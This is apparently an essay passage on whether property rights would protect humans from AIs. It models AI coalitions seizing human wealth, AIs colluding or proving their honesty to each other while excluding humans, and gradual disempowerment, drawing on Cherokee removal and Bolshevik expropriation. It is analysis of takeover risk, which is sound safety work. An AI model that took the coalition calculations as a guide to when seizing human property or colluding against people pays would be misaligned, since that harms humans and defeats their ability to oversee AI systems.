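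Russia's output per head eventually settled at around 40% of its prewar level. About 20 of the 60 points lost were lost by 1917, so the Bolsheviks' seizures can explain at most 40. The civil war must explain some of those. Spain's economy shrank by more than a quarter during its civil war in the 1930s. A fall of a quarter would have taken Russia from 80% to 60%, leaving about 20 points for expropriation to explain. Production in the Confederacy fell by half during the American Civil War, and a fall that large would account for all of Russia's losses after 1917.

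But the timing supports Assadi. Half of the decline in large-scale industry happened in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and the losses were concentrated in the sectors the government was nationalizing. When the fighting died down, large state factories began to grow slowly, but farming did not recover. A general recovery began only in 1922, after the government again allowed private trade and small private businesses. Expropriation probably caused a large part of the collapse after 1917, although nobody can say exactly how much.

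Robbing idle humans would not necessarily do similar damage. The Bolsheviks took property from people who were running factories and growing food. Peasants who expected to lose their surplus had no reason to grow more than they needed to survive. Human shareholders who do no work cannot respond by working less. Production would fall only if the seizure frightened AIs into cutting back their own work or investment.

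The cancelled debt is a closer parallel, because the foreign lenders were not producing anything in Russia. The country had borrowed $4.5 billion during the world war, almost all of it from Britain and France. Harrison and Markevich describe the default as perhaps the largest up to that time and the longest in history. It lasted until 1987, when the Soviet Union made a token repayment and returned to the international bond market. Being shut out for nearly seventy years harmed the Soviet Union, but it still industrialized and built nuclear weapons. Taking property from idle owners seems to have done the country much less harm than taking it from farmers.

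The Russian case does support another of Assadi's claims, that insecurity hurts even those whose own property is safe, because there is less for them to buy. When the First World War stopped Russia's grain exports, officials expected the grain to go on sale at home. Much of it never did, partly because factories had switched to war production, leaving farmers with little to buy. This happened before the Bolsheviks confiscated anything. If a seizure frightened some AIs into working less, the resulting shortages could therefore spread well beyond those AIs.

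### What each AI stands to gain or lose

Suppose AIs with 60% of the world's wealth form a coalition and split the 10% that humans own, in proportion to what each AI already has. Each AI's holdings grow by 10/60, or about 17%. Suppose also that the seizure leaves each of them with a chance *q* of losing everything later. An AI that cares only about its average wealth does better to abstain if

1.167 × (1 − q) < 1

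which is true when *q* is more than one in seven, or about 14%.

The danger could well be that large, because a successful coalition will be tempted to continue. It now has 70% of all wealth, and the AIs outside it have the other 30%. Robbing them would increase the coalition's holdings by another 43%, a much larger percentage gain than it got from robbing the humans. After that, its members could take more only from each other.

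A partial loss deters less than ruin does. If the danger is an economic collapse in which AIs lose 60% of their wealth, they do better to abstain only if the chance of collapse exceeds about 24%. Distant losses may also deter less. Suppose an AI cares only a tenth as much about losing its savings in fifty years as about losing them today. It would treat a 20% chance of that distant loss like a 2% loss now, and would join the coalition.

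Humans will probably own a smaller and smaller share of the world's wealth as AIs grow richer. If humans own 0.1%, each AI in the coalition gains only about 0.17% by seizing it, and a one in 600 chance of later ruin is enough to cancel that gain. But seizing such a small share may also do less damage to the property system. The table assumes that seizing 10% of all wealth creates a 20% chance of later ruin, and compares two ways this chance could fall as the seized share shrinks.

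| Share of wealth that humans own | Gain to each AI in the coalition | Chance of ruin that cancels the gain | Chance of ruin if it falls in proportion to the amount | Chance of ruin if it falls with the square of the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 14% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.17% | 0.2% | 0.002% |

AIs should always abstain if the chance of ruin falls in proportion to the amount taken, but only while humans still own a lot if it falls with the square of that amount. There is no evidence about which is closer to the truth. AIs might think that emptying every human account breaks an important rule, however little the accounts contain. They might also consider it trivial, or decide that humans are a special case whose treatment isn't evidence about their own prospects.

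Owning little could also protect humans, because a gain of 0.17% is so small that organizing the seizure might use more resources than it brought in. An AI would have to be very confident that the others would not resist before it tried to take so little.

### Leaving the policing to others

So far the calculation shows only when an AI should refuse to join a seizure. Stopping a seizure is harder to justify. Suppose a hundred equally wealthy AIs would each lose 1 if a thief went unpunished, and any one of them could stop the thief for 5. As a group, they would save 100 by spending 5. But an AI that acts alone spends 5 to save itself 1, so none of them acts.

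Unequal wealth can solve this problem. An AI that owned a tenth of the group's wealth would lose 10 if the thief succeeded, so it would be willing to spend 5 to stop the theft, which would protect everyone. But an AI much richer than the others is also closer to being able to rob them all.

AIs may still fail to act when policing would pay for each of them individually. Suppose that stopping the thief saves every AI 10 and costs 5, and that one volunteer is enough. Each AI would rather act than let the thief succeed, but would prefer another AI to do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If every AI acts with the same probability, and none could do better by changing its own, the chance that none of the *n* AIs acts is

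(cost / benefit)^(n/(n − 1))

This chance is 25% with two AIs and almost 50% with a hundred. A larger population has more potential police, but each has more reason to think somebody else will deal with the problem.

AIs could take turns policing one another, or pay for a police force. Each would be tempted to skip its turn or avoid paying, and the others would have to decide who should punish it. Human governments can collect taxes for the police because they are stronger than any taxpayer. AIs could create a similarly strong authority, but it might use its strength to rob them, as Andrew Jackson's government robbed the Cherokee.

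Assadi discusses a more inventive solution, the treaty bot, an AI that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. A treaty bot could be told to stop any seizure, whoever commits it, and it would have no savings of its own to spare. Assadi points out that one party could secretly build in a back door, and that less capable parties might be unable to inspect the design. Treaty bots could also help thieves, since a coalition could use one to stop its members from informing or defecting.

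Copies of one model may cooperate more easily. A copy tempted to leave the policing to others can infer that the other copies are thinking the same thing, and that nobody will act unless it does. But this helps only if the copies are inclined to protect the owners.

### Making enforcement worthwhile

Repeated dealing gives an AI a reason to be honest. Suppose it earns 1 from each honest deal with a partner, or can cheat once for 5 and lose that partner's business for good. If there is a 90% chance after each deal that they will deal again, the future deals are worth 9 on average, so the AI does better by staying honest. If the chance is 75%, they are worth only 3, so it does better by cheating.

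In a large economy, most pairs of AIs will deal with each other too rarely for this to work. An AI can still have reason to be honest if others would hear about its cheating and also refuse to deal with it, since it would then lose business everywhere. A boycott like this partly avoids the free-riding problem, because avoiding a known thief is usually in an AI's own interest. But the AIs have to recognize the thief, which may be difficult if it can open accounts under a new name or pass its loot to a fresh copy.

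A community can also enforce rules that are bad for owners. Assadi describes hunter-gatherer bands that expected good hunters to share their kills. The bands ridiculed, shunned, and sometimes killed those who refused. He uses this example to show that property rights are not an innate human value. The example also shows that collective punishment can support almost any rule, including one that requires the idle rich to give up what they own.

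Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, doubt that reputation alone would keep order among advanced AIs. They discuss Robert Ellickson, who argues in *Order Without Law* that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes mostly through informal norms. Formal law matters more as dealings grow more complex and more of them are between strangers, and Salib and Goldstein expect an AI economy to be an extreme case.

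Clear rules help most when no AI can stop a thief alone. Suppose two groups of AIs each have savings of 100, and a stronger AI tries to take 40 from one of them. The theft fails only if both groups resist, and resisting costs each group 10. If the group not under attack believes that a successful thief would have a 50% chance of taking 40 from it next, stopping the theft saves it 20 on average. Since it pays the 10 even if the theft succeeds, it should resist only if it is more than 50% sure that the other group will too.

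The thief can exploit this uncertainty by attacking one group at a time and assuring the other that it is safe. The two groups are better protected if they agree in advance exactly what counts as a seizure, because each then knows when the other will resist. Salib and Goldstein cite several scholars, including Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, who analyze law as a way for people to coordinate like this. Such an agreement works less well against a takeover whose steps each look legal, because the groups may disagree about whether anyone has broken the rule.

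Rewards are a more direct remedy. In the example of the hundred AIs, a payment of more than 4 would persuade one of them to stop the thief. Rewards could also lead plotters to report each other. Each member of the coalition that planned to split the humans' 10% expected to gain 17%. If the first to report the plot earned a reward worth 20% of its holdings, informing would pay better than taking part, and each member would need to report before another did. Fines on the plotters could fund the reward.

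An AI might falsely report a plot to collect the reward or ruin a rival, so someone would have to check reports. Informers also have to believe that exposing the plot will stop it. If it would still succeed one time in four, the 20% reward is worth only 15% on average, less than the gain from taking part. Yudkowsky and Soares's story of the children who paid informers from a treasure chest had the same weakness. Rewards work best against small plots, when AIs still expect the law to be enforced.

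### Peace through trade with humans

Salib and Goldstein rely on a different motive, the gains from trade between AIs and humans. In their prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs, a side that attacks while the other is peaceful gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if they ignore each other, each gets 3,000. Contracts also let the two sides make many small trades, and each trade earns each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack.

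This assumes that trade will last. If each trade had a 0.1% chance of being the last, the two sides could expect about a thousand trades worth 3,000 in total, and a surprise attack would be worth more. Peace is worth more only if that chance is below 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when trade is very valuable, because each side may attack for fear that the other will. They suggest giving AIs rights before AIs are dangerous, to show that humans intend to cooperate.

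Trade could continue even if AIs became better than humans at every task. An AI that spends an hour maintaining servers loses an hour of more valuable work, so it may gain by paying a person to do it. Salib and Goldstein think such trade could last a very long time, but they accept that legal rights "will do little good if human comparative advantage runs out". That might happen if AIs were short of something humans also need to live, such as energy. Keeping people alive could then use resources worth more to AIs than human work.

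The damage from fighting is another reason for peace. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% from a war, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. But by the same reasoning, humans could bargain for less as AIs grew stronger. If AIs were certain to win, they could expect 80% from a war, and humans could bargain for at most 20%. If that war would destroy only 1% of resources, the most humans could bargain for would fall to 1%.

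Salib and Goldstein say much less about how AIs would treat each other. They oppose giving AIs a right to reproduce, partly because they worry that AIs able to coordinate easily with many copies of themselves might lose their reasons to cooperate with humans.

Trade could give AIs a motive to police one another. An AI that pays people to maintain its servers would lose their work if another AI drove them from their homes, so it has a direct reason to defend them. This motive is more dependable than the fear of being the next target, because the AI does not have to guess what other AIs would conclude from the seizure. Free-riding is also less of a problem, since much of the benefit goes to the AI that intervenes. But this motive would protect only people whose work AIs still want to buy.

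## Whether the protection would cover humans

Humans with nothing to sell would depend on AIs treating human property as part of the system they defend. AIs could instead protect each other's property and leave humans out. In the online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs would strongly prefer this. They imagine two AIs that agree on what each owns and promise to negotiate before touching the other's things. Such an agreement would not require the AIs to accept that humans own most of the Earth if humans could not resist much.

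Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that robbing humans would give an AI a reputation as a thief. Someone who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his own barn does not conclude that the man steals from his neighbours. People never respected the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they did not respect the property of people from other cultures either.

They also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and let the mice make all the big decisions by running over a board of options. Nobody could predict when a revolution would come, but they expect the mice to end up with little or no real power. The comparison is a little unfair to Assadi, because the people in that city have no stake in mouse law, while AIs in his future would hold their own savings under the same law as humans. Whether that shared stake helps humans depends on how much a theft from them would reveal about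 the thief.

Suppose one AI in ten would cheat other AIs, and all of these cheats would also rob humans. If only 5% of the honest AIs would rob humans, an AI caught robbing a human has a 69% chance of being a cheat, and other AIs should avoid it. If 90% of the honest AIs would rob humans, the chance is only 11%, barely more than for an AI picked at random, so the robbery would give other AIs little reason to distrust it.

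Respect for human property could therefore sustain itself once almost all AIs practise it, but contempt for human property could sustain itself in the same way. Early habits may determine which one lasts, which is a good reason to bring AIs into the human system early, as Assadi proposes. Respect could still erode if each generation of AIs is slightly more willing to rob humans than the last, because theft would damage a thief's reputation a little less with each generation.

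### Whether AIs can prove that they are honest

An AI may not need to judge other AIs by how they treat humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to make inspection easier, or build a third AI that both trust. Humans could not take part in such deals, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves and are more like brains than like software with provable behaviour. He adds that sharing weights may give AIs no advantage over humans, because people can scan human brains too. This last point seems weak, because Assadi agreed on AXRP that people understand the insides of AIs better than they understand human brains. Filan had observed that a developer can record an AI's training data and look at all of its artificial neurons.

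AIs could also learn a lot about each other without reading minds. Assadi said that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand situations to check for fraud. An AI could allow this by handing over a copy of itself. A copy that would cheat in 1% of situations has about a 0.004% chance of passing a thousand tests, but one that would cheat in only 0.1% has a 37% chance. The tests would prove little if the copy could recognize them, or if it would cheat only for a prize too large to fake.

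Opacity is an obstacle, but AIs would have strong reasons to overcome it, because reliable promises would make many kinds of deals possible. As they succeeded, humans would lose protection, because an AI that could prove it would rob only humans would do little harm to its reputation by robbing them. Assadi thinks humans might also be able to prove how they would behave, through a digital emulation of a person's brain or an AI trained on records of that person. But proof that humans are honest wouldn't give an AI a reason to leave their property alone.

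### Ants, pigs and the ice cream seller

Assadi points out that organizations of very different sophistication coexist. Amazon has legal structures and software that a beach ice cream seller might not understand after ten years of lessons, yet it doesn't take his ice cream. On this view, anyone who starts out in a shared property system keeps the rights they can understand, even if others later make deals too complex for them to understand.

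However, the ice cream seller has protection that humans might lack. Courts and police stronger than Amazon would punish the company for robbing him, and his stock is worth almost nothing to it. The example does show that parties can live under the same law despite a large gap in sophistication. But it depends on someone enforcing that law for the weaker party, and whether anyone would do so for humans is the point in dispute.

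Filan accepted on AXRP that few differences in ability are big enough to shut the weaker party out, but he thought there were probably some. Language lets humans coordinate in ways that animals cannot, and he thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had every ability of this kind. Assadi replied that AIs with a new ability would still have to worry about later AIs with an even better one. Filan agreed that having exactly one such leap left was about as unlikely as having none left. This supports Assadi's argument as long as AIs expect more leaps. If they learn that they have made the last one, he has to rely on the threat of a strike by weaker AIs.

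Assadi's point about ants has a similar gap. Humans do not trade with insects because they share no language with them. People who could explain wages to ants might hire them to clean the insides of pipes, and they might give mosquitoes artificial blood in exchange for not biting. But an ant that could talk would still need something to offer, or some way to resist, before a builder would spare its nest. Although humans can talk to AIs, they have no work to offer in Assadi's future.

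Pigs are a harder case for him, because animals seem to understand the idea of not wanting to die. Assadi replied that animals kill too and so break their side of any bargain, but this did not satisfy Filan. If strong AIs spare humans only so that still stronger AIs will spare them, the humans' behavior should not matter. By the same logic, people should spare even badly behaved pigs in the hope that AIs will one day spare people.

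Filan seems to be right about this. If good behaviour does matter, humans have some control over their own safety, and Assadi said he would not be at all optimistic about people who carried out terrorism against AIs. But behaving well is clearly not enough. Chickens do not kill people, and people eat them in enormous numbers. (Assadi thought that chickens the size of dinosaurs would kill people, so their restraint may not count for much.)

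Assadi also thought that pigs are unlucky to be unusually good to eat, whereas human bodies contain only a tiny part of the matter humans control, so an AI would gain very little by turning people into raw material. This is some reason to worry less about extinction, but not about expropriation, since it implies that nearly everything worth taking from humans is their property.

### A coalition with no use for its weakest member

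AIs could fear being robbed next and still agree to rob humans. In a simple model of how this could happen, any coalition with more than half of a group's total power can expel the other members and take their property. Expelled members lose all their power. Everyone wants above all to avoid expulsion, and after that to have as large a share of the remaining power as possible. Nobody can make a binding promise, and everyone can foresee what each expulsion would lead to.

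If three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two of them can expel the third. But if the two stronger AIs expel the weakest, the AI with power 5 will have more than half of the remaining power of 9 and can expel its partner. The AI with power 4 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker AI in every other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three survive.

If humans join the group with a power of 0.1, the total is 12.1, and the three AIs have 12 of it. They can expel the humans and return to the group of three, where no pair is stable. Each AI would be right to fear the expulsion of another AI, but expelling humans endangers none of them.

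Humans could not save themselves by joining two of the AIs against the third. If they joined the AIs with powers 3 and 4, the coalition would have a power of 7.1, and the AI with power 4 would have more than half of that and could expel its allies. Humans with a power of 2 would be much better off, because the same coalition would have a power of 9 and no member would have more than half. The AIs with powers 3 and 4 would prefer this coalition to one with the strongest AI, because their own shares would be larger, so they would expel the strongest AI. The threshold is a power of 1, the difference in power between the two weaker AIs. Below that, humans are too weak to make any coalition stable.

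These results depend heavily on the assumptions:

- **Expulsion costs nothing.** Expelling humans raises the strongest AI's share of power only from 41.3% to 41.7%. Even a small fight could cost more than that.
- **Property brings no power.** Humans might own far more than their power of 0.1 suggests. If the strongest AI could use what it took to gain more than 2 units of power, it would be stronger than the other two combined. They would then have good reason to stop the seizure, unless they could be sure of an even division.
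- **Nobody can make binding promises.** If AIs could bind themselves, 3 and 4 could expel 5 and agree to stop there. AIs would be less safe from each other, and humans would be no safer, because two AIs have a majority without them.
- **Expelling humans changes nothing between the AIs.** Each AI's decision depends only on who is left and how strong they are.

Requiring a larger majority would not help humans, because the three AIs have more than 99% of the power. The last assumption matters most. Assadi thinks that robbing humans would change what AIs expect of each other, and the model leaves this possibility out. The model can't refute his view, but it shows that AIs' fear of being robbed next protects humans only if AIs treat the robbery of humans as a precedent.

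### Dividing lines

Whether a robbery sets a precedent depends partly on how the robbers choose their victims. Some differences between groups are so obvious that everyone expects others to take sides based on them. The difference between humans and AIs could easily become such a dividing line.

An obvious line between AIs and humans reduces the need for secret plotting. If AIs already expect each other to side against humans, plotters might have to approach only 20 of them instead of the 500 in the earlier example. With the same 1% chance that each recruit reports the plot, the chance that it stays secret rises from less than 1% to 82%. The other AIs would join when the seizure began, because they would expect everyone else to do so.

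The line between humans and AIs also gives the robbers a natural place to stop. If AIs robbed every owner with savings below some limit, any AI could wonder how soon the limit would rise. If they robbed all humans, there would be no second group of humans to rob, and the AIs might treat the seizure as a special case. The AIs' fear of being robbed next would then do little to prevent the seizure.

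Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans just because there is a natural division between the two. Most natural divisions do not lead to war, and few wars are wars of extermination. He asks why coalitions would not include both humans and AIs, or why, once humans are obsolete, some AIs would not unite against other AIs. He also thinks current models have no alien culture, and finds their values closer to his own than the average person's are.

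A dividing line between humans and AIs does not make conflict inevitable, but coalitions of humans and AIs become less likely as humans stop working. An AI may side with a human colleague it needs, but it has less reason to side with a shareholder who only collects dividends. Even if AIs fight mainly among themselves, both the winners and the losers could still take what humans own.

Lines between groups can also shift after people have accepted them, which gives AIs near the border a reason to worry. Assadi's example is Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote the confession that begins "First they came". He had no objection to discrimination against Jews until the Nazi regime extended it to Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The border between humans and AIs could be just as unclear if there were emulated people or humans with artificial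 parts in their brains. An AI trained to continue a dead person's business might be unsure which side it was on.

Humans could make it harder to steal only from them by mixing their property with that of AIs. Suppose a pension fund belongs 30% to humans and 70% to retired AIs. A thief that emptied it would rob mostly AIs. To take only the human share, the thief would need a rule that singled out humans, and the retired AIs would accept that rule only if they believed no later rule would single them out. If humans kept their savings in separate funds under separate courts, a thief could empty those funds without taking any AI's money.

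Shared law therefore probably protects humans better than separate law does. The American bills against AI personhood would sharpen the legal divide between humans and AIs, because AIs that cannot own property under human law have a reason to create their own law. Assadi makes a similar argument from slave revolts, in which rebels often killed free people indiscriminately. After Haiti's independence, for example, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained. Assadi thinks denying rights to AIs is the surest way to unite them against humans.

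### What conquerors left alone

Assadi argues that total expropriation has been rare even when one people conquered another. He told Filan on AXRP that the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. He also said that the Spanish ennobled the Aztec royal family to make Mexico easier to run. These conquerors held back because their subjects could pay taxes or help to govern. Humans who do no work could be taxed only on their property, and AIs could collect more by taking the property itself.

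Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited the expropriators. By his account, parts of which he says are disputed, rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost most of its technology. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found family bands with no government to negotiate with. The two sides killed each other in scattered attacks. The British sent the few survivors to a penal colony, where they died out, although descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters are still alive.

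Assadi sees two differences between Tasmania and the future he proposes. The gap in technology was enormous, and the Tasmanians and the British had never shared a property system. Filan pointed out that the gap between humans and AIs will presumably become that large too. Assadi agreed, but expects humans and AIs to have shared a system for a very long time by then. The Cherokee case is a better test than Tasmania of whether a long history of shared rules helps, because the Cherokees had dealt with the United States under treaties for more than fifty years when the army expelled them.

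### The Cherokees

Assadi contrasts Jefferson's policy, which he thinks was working, with Jackson's, which he considers irrational. Historians' accounts make the two presidents look more alike. According to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cherokee Removal*, American officials began urging the Cherokees to take up settled farming in the late 1780s, before Jefferson became president. Many did, and they established courts, published a newspaper and, in 1827, adopted a written constitution. But Jefferson had long thought of moving the eastern tribes beyond the Mississippi, and after 1803 he tried to persuade the Cherokees to go.

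In 1802, the federal government also promised Georgia that it would end Indian landholding in the state. In return, Georgia gave up its claims to land further west, as the textbook chapter *Indian Removal* explains. The United States had therefore made incompatible promises to Georgia and the Cherokees a generation before Jackson took office, and it later kept its promise to Georgia, the stronger of the two.

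Assadi is right that prejudice played a large part, but the New Georgia Encyclopedia also lists the demand for cotton land and the discovery of gold among the causes. In *Unworthy republic*, Saunt describes removal as a policy that southern slave owners supported and Wall Street financed. An AI could act for similar reasons without hating humans.

The federal government budgeted $500,000 for removal and spent about $75 million, according to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a New York Times review of Saunt's book. Jackson and his commanders also expected a short war against the Seminoles who refused to leave Florida and underestimated their resistance, according to *Continued Conflicts over Indian Lands*. This supports Assadi's view that removal was a bad bargain for the country. But planters and speculators gained much of the land while the federal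 government paid the bill, which shows that a seizure can be irrational for a whole society and still profit the people who push for it.

The evidence is weaker for his claim that removal made other tribes distrust the United States. The government and the tribes kept making treaties for another thirty years. American Indian magazine's *1871* counts about 368 treaties ratified between 1778 and 1868. Trust was probably not a major reason for them. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes early treaties as a practical choice for colonizers who could not defeat the tribes in war. After 1812, settlers outnumbered the tribes, and tribes that were poor and under pressure rarely had any choice but to sell their land. Many agreed only because of fraud or threats.

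Other research also suggests that power shaped how the United States treated the tribes. Wood, in a thesis on the treaties, found that the government obtained land mainly by purchase early in the century and later took it by force. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, likewise attributes the terms of the treaties to the difference in power between the two sides. Those terms became harsher as the United States grew stronger. A government loses little by breaking its promises if the next tribe is too weak to refuse a deal. Humans who depended on AIs for everything would be in much the same position as that tribe.

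Removal also did not cause the collapse that Assadi expects after a large expropriation. Saunt summarizes the usual account, in which investment flowed into the lower Mississippi Valley once the original inhabitants had gone. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* (2022) notes critically that the standard history of the American economy credits its growth to secure private property as well as abundant land. White investors apparently did not take the seizure of Cherokee land as a sign that their own land was at risk. This is strong evidence that people can rob one easily distinguished group while keeping property secure for everyone else.

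### Who could have stopped the settlers

The settlers were breaking the law. A 1791 treaty, quoted in Digital History's *removal timeline*, barred American citizens from entering Cherokee country without a passport from a governor or someone else the president had authorized. In 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that the federal government was obliged to keep white intruders out of Indian lands, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Indian Removal*.

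For a time, the government did keep some of them out. In December 1830, the Cherokee Phoenix, the Cherokee newspaper, printed letters about federal troops sent to stop people from digging for gold on Cherokee land. Georgia's governor, George Gilmer, complained to Jackson that their commander had been "very severe to the gold diggers" and asked him to withdraw the troops. The War Department replied that it had already ordered them into winter quarters. In the order, it said it hoped Georgia's legislature would keep the peace from then on, so the government was leaving the Cherokees' protection to the state that wanted their land.

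Assadi partly blames a lack of police. Gilmer wrote that the gold country was too large for soldiers alone to control, but he wanted the soldiers gone, so he had a reason to call them useless. He also reported that the Cherokees were digging more gold than before, when fear of the whites had held them back. If that was true, the troops were protecting them. Stopping every intruder might have taken more soldiers, but Jackson's government chose to withdraw the ones it had.

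Georgia meanwhile extended its own law over the Cherokees but wrote special rules for them, so they did not gain the protection of shared law. They could not dig for gold on their own land. A contract between a Cherokee and a white man was invalid unless two white witnesses confirmed it, which in practice cancelled most of what white people owed Cherokees. AIs could similarly keep humans inside a common legal system while making human claims almost impossible to enforce.

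The Cherokees also had allies in Washington, and Congress passed the Indian Removal Act of 1830 by only a very narrow margin. Jackson refused to enforce the Supreme Court's ruling in their favour. In 1835, a minority faction signed a removal treaty without the authority of the Cherokee government, and the Senate ratified it by a single vote, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia. The principal chief, John Ross, collected 16,000 Cherokee signatures against it. The next president, Martin Van Buren, was inclined to give the Cherokees more time, but Georgia's governor warned that using federal troops to protect them would put the state in direct conflict with the federal government. In 1838 Van Buren sent the army to remove them, and between 4,000 and 5,000 people died.

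The close votes suggest that the outcome was not inevitable. But the Cherokees' defenders had to win every time, because a single defeat would mean losing the land permanently.

The federal government had a legal duty to stop the settlers and far more soldiers than Georgia. But using those soldiers would have risked a fight with one of its own states to protect people who could not vote and had little to offer. An AI strong enough to stop a theft from humans could face the same choice if it needed the thief as a trading partner and did not need the victims.

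## Losses that policing would not prevent

Even if AIs stopped every seizure, humans could lose most of what they own while everyone obeyed property rules, or broke them so slightly that nobody responded. Suppose a family's property would otherwise keep its value, but each year 2% of what remains passes to AIs. After 50 years the family has about 36% left, and after 100 years about 13%. This loss involves no seizure that anyone could stop, so it could happen even if every AI's chance of attempting one were zero.

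### Takings too small to punish

Some of that 2% could be plain theft. Suppose a hundred AIs each skim 0.02% a year from the savings of ten million people with $500,000 each, perhaps through invented fees. Each person loses $100 a year to each AI, or $10,000 altogether. If it costs $300 to trace and recover each $100, no victim will try, even though each AI collects $1 billion a year.

Other AIs may not step in either, because small, regular losses to humans might not make those AIs fear for their own savings. But this is probably the easiest kind of loss to prevent. Victims could pool their claims, and a combined case worth $1 billion would pay for a lot of detective work. Someone would have to notice the pattern first, though, and humans might depend on AIs for that.

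### Contracts and taxes

A property system also enforces agreements, and enforcing them can hurt an owner who did not understand what they signed. Suppose an AI offers a homeowner $30,000 for the right to take a $300,000 house if a financial index passes a certain level within ten years. The owner puts the chance at 5%, so the expected loss is $15,000 and the offer looks generous. The AI knows the chance is 40%, which makes the expected loss $120,000. If the index passes that level, AIs that take property rights seriously will help evict the owner.

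Better records would solve only part of this problem. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through registered corporations that can own property. Anyone dealing with an agent could check a public register to see whether it was authorized to make the deal. The homeowner could use the register to rule out an impostor, but not to find out that the odds were bad. To learn that, they would need an AI adviser that was loyal to them and about as capable as the AI making the offer. The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will have truthful advisers if developers succeed in aligning AIs. That is plausible, but then the adviser's loyalty would protect the owner, rather than mutual policing.

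Taxes can move property without the owner's agreement. Assadi's list of rights for AIs does not include the vote, but AIs might gain it later or use their wealth to influence politicians. They could then get a land tax passed that charges everyone the same rate. Suppose every plot is worth 100 and the tax is 3 a year. An AI with a data centre on its plot earns 8 and keeps 5. A family that lives on its plot and grows food there gets 2 from it, so each year it must find another 1 or sell some land. Land would gradually and legally pass to AIs.

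### Jefferson's pressured sales

Assadi prefers Jefferson's policy towards the Cherokees to Jackson's, but he agreed when Filan pointed out on AXRP that Jefferson's policy also involved some expropriation. He described it as a "semi-coerced sale", in which the United States would offer a tribe ploughs and training in exchange for perhaps nine-tenths of its land, then recognize its borders around the rest. Assadi called the policy economically rational, but said he was not claiming it was just.

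In *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, a private 1803 letter to the governor of the Indiana Territory, Jefferson explained how the United States would pressure tribes to give up land. Government trading houses would sell goods at cost, which private traders could not match. Influential tribe members would run up debts there and agree to give up land once they owed more than they could pay. Monticello's *President Jefferson and Indian Nations* notes that Jefferson told his agents never to coerce a sale. But he also wrote to Harrison that the tribes must see "we have only to shut our hand to crush them", and that the United States would seize the whole country of any tribe that went to war. Harrison bought millions of acres between 1803 and 1805, according to *Indian Land Cessions*.

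In the same letter, Jefferson promised the tribes effective protection against wrongs by Americans. He saw no conflict between protecting the tribes from theft and pushing them into debt. Even if the government had kept every settler off their land, it could still have bought most of it.

AIs could put similar pressure on humans who live off their property and have no wages to repay a loan with. For example, an AI could lend cheaply to people who need medical treatment, with their shares as security, and take the shares when the borrowers cannot repay. Whether this is expropriation depends on whether an owner with no real alternative has consented, and another AI that would rather not intervene could easily decide that the owner has consented.

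### Poorer than AIs, or poorer than before

Assadi expects AIs to control most property "kind of regardless" of what people do, because AIs will earn higher wages and invest them. He sees no reason for humans to fight a war over this. If humans fight anyway, or deny AIs all rights, he thinks they may end up, like the Cherokees, with less than they were supposed to get.

Humans can fall far behind without anyone taking anything from them. Suppose they start with 90% of all property and AIs with 10%, and all of it earns 5% a year. Humans spend 4% of their property each year, while AIs reinvest everything they earn. After a century, humans are 2.7 times as rich as when they started, but their share has fallen to about 16%. If AIs also take 2% of human property each year, human property shrinks by 1% a year, and humans lose almost two-thirds of it over the century.

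Writers disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe for humans to grow richer while their share shrinks. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson was content for humans' retirement income to buy them a "comfortable if not central place" in a vast, rich universe. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call a similar outcome relative disempowerment and consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humans could no longer direct the economy towards ends they had chosen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that calling such a loss existential requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if humans have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

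Part of the disagreement is about facts. AIs may want the same land and energy that humans need, and could outbid humans for them. Someone whose income doubles while food and energy prices rise fivefold may be unable to afford enough of either. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment. The comfortable retirement Hanson describes for humans is possible only if they can still afford necessities, which seems less likely as their share of wealth shrinks.

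### Losing influence without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with influence than property. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because those institutions need human work. Wages make up about 60% of American economic output, and workers spend them on things that people want. If AIs do the work, that money goes elsewhere, and companies have less reason to produce what humans need.

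Governments also depend on citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies, because their autocratic governments needed educated workers. Governments that live off oil need their citizens less, and governments that live off taxes on AI could be in the same position. If they had AI police and soldiers, they would also have less to fear from a revolt.

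This can happen without any AI intending it. A company replaces its staff with AIs because its competitors have done so, and a government automates its army to keep up with other countries. Each AI may do exactly what its owner asks. Since each step is an ordinary purchase or policy, other AIs have nothing to police. The result could be a takeover that no AI attempted, in which humans keep the legal title to their property but lose any means of defending it.

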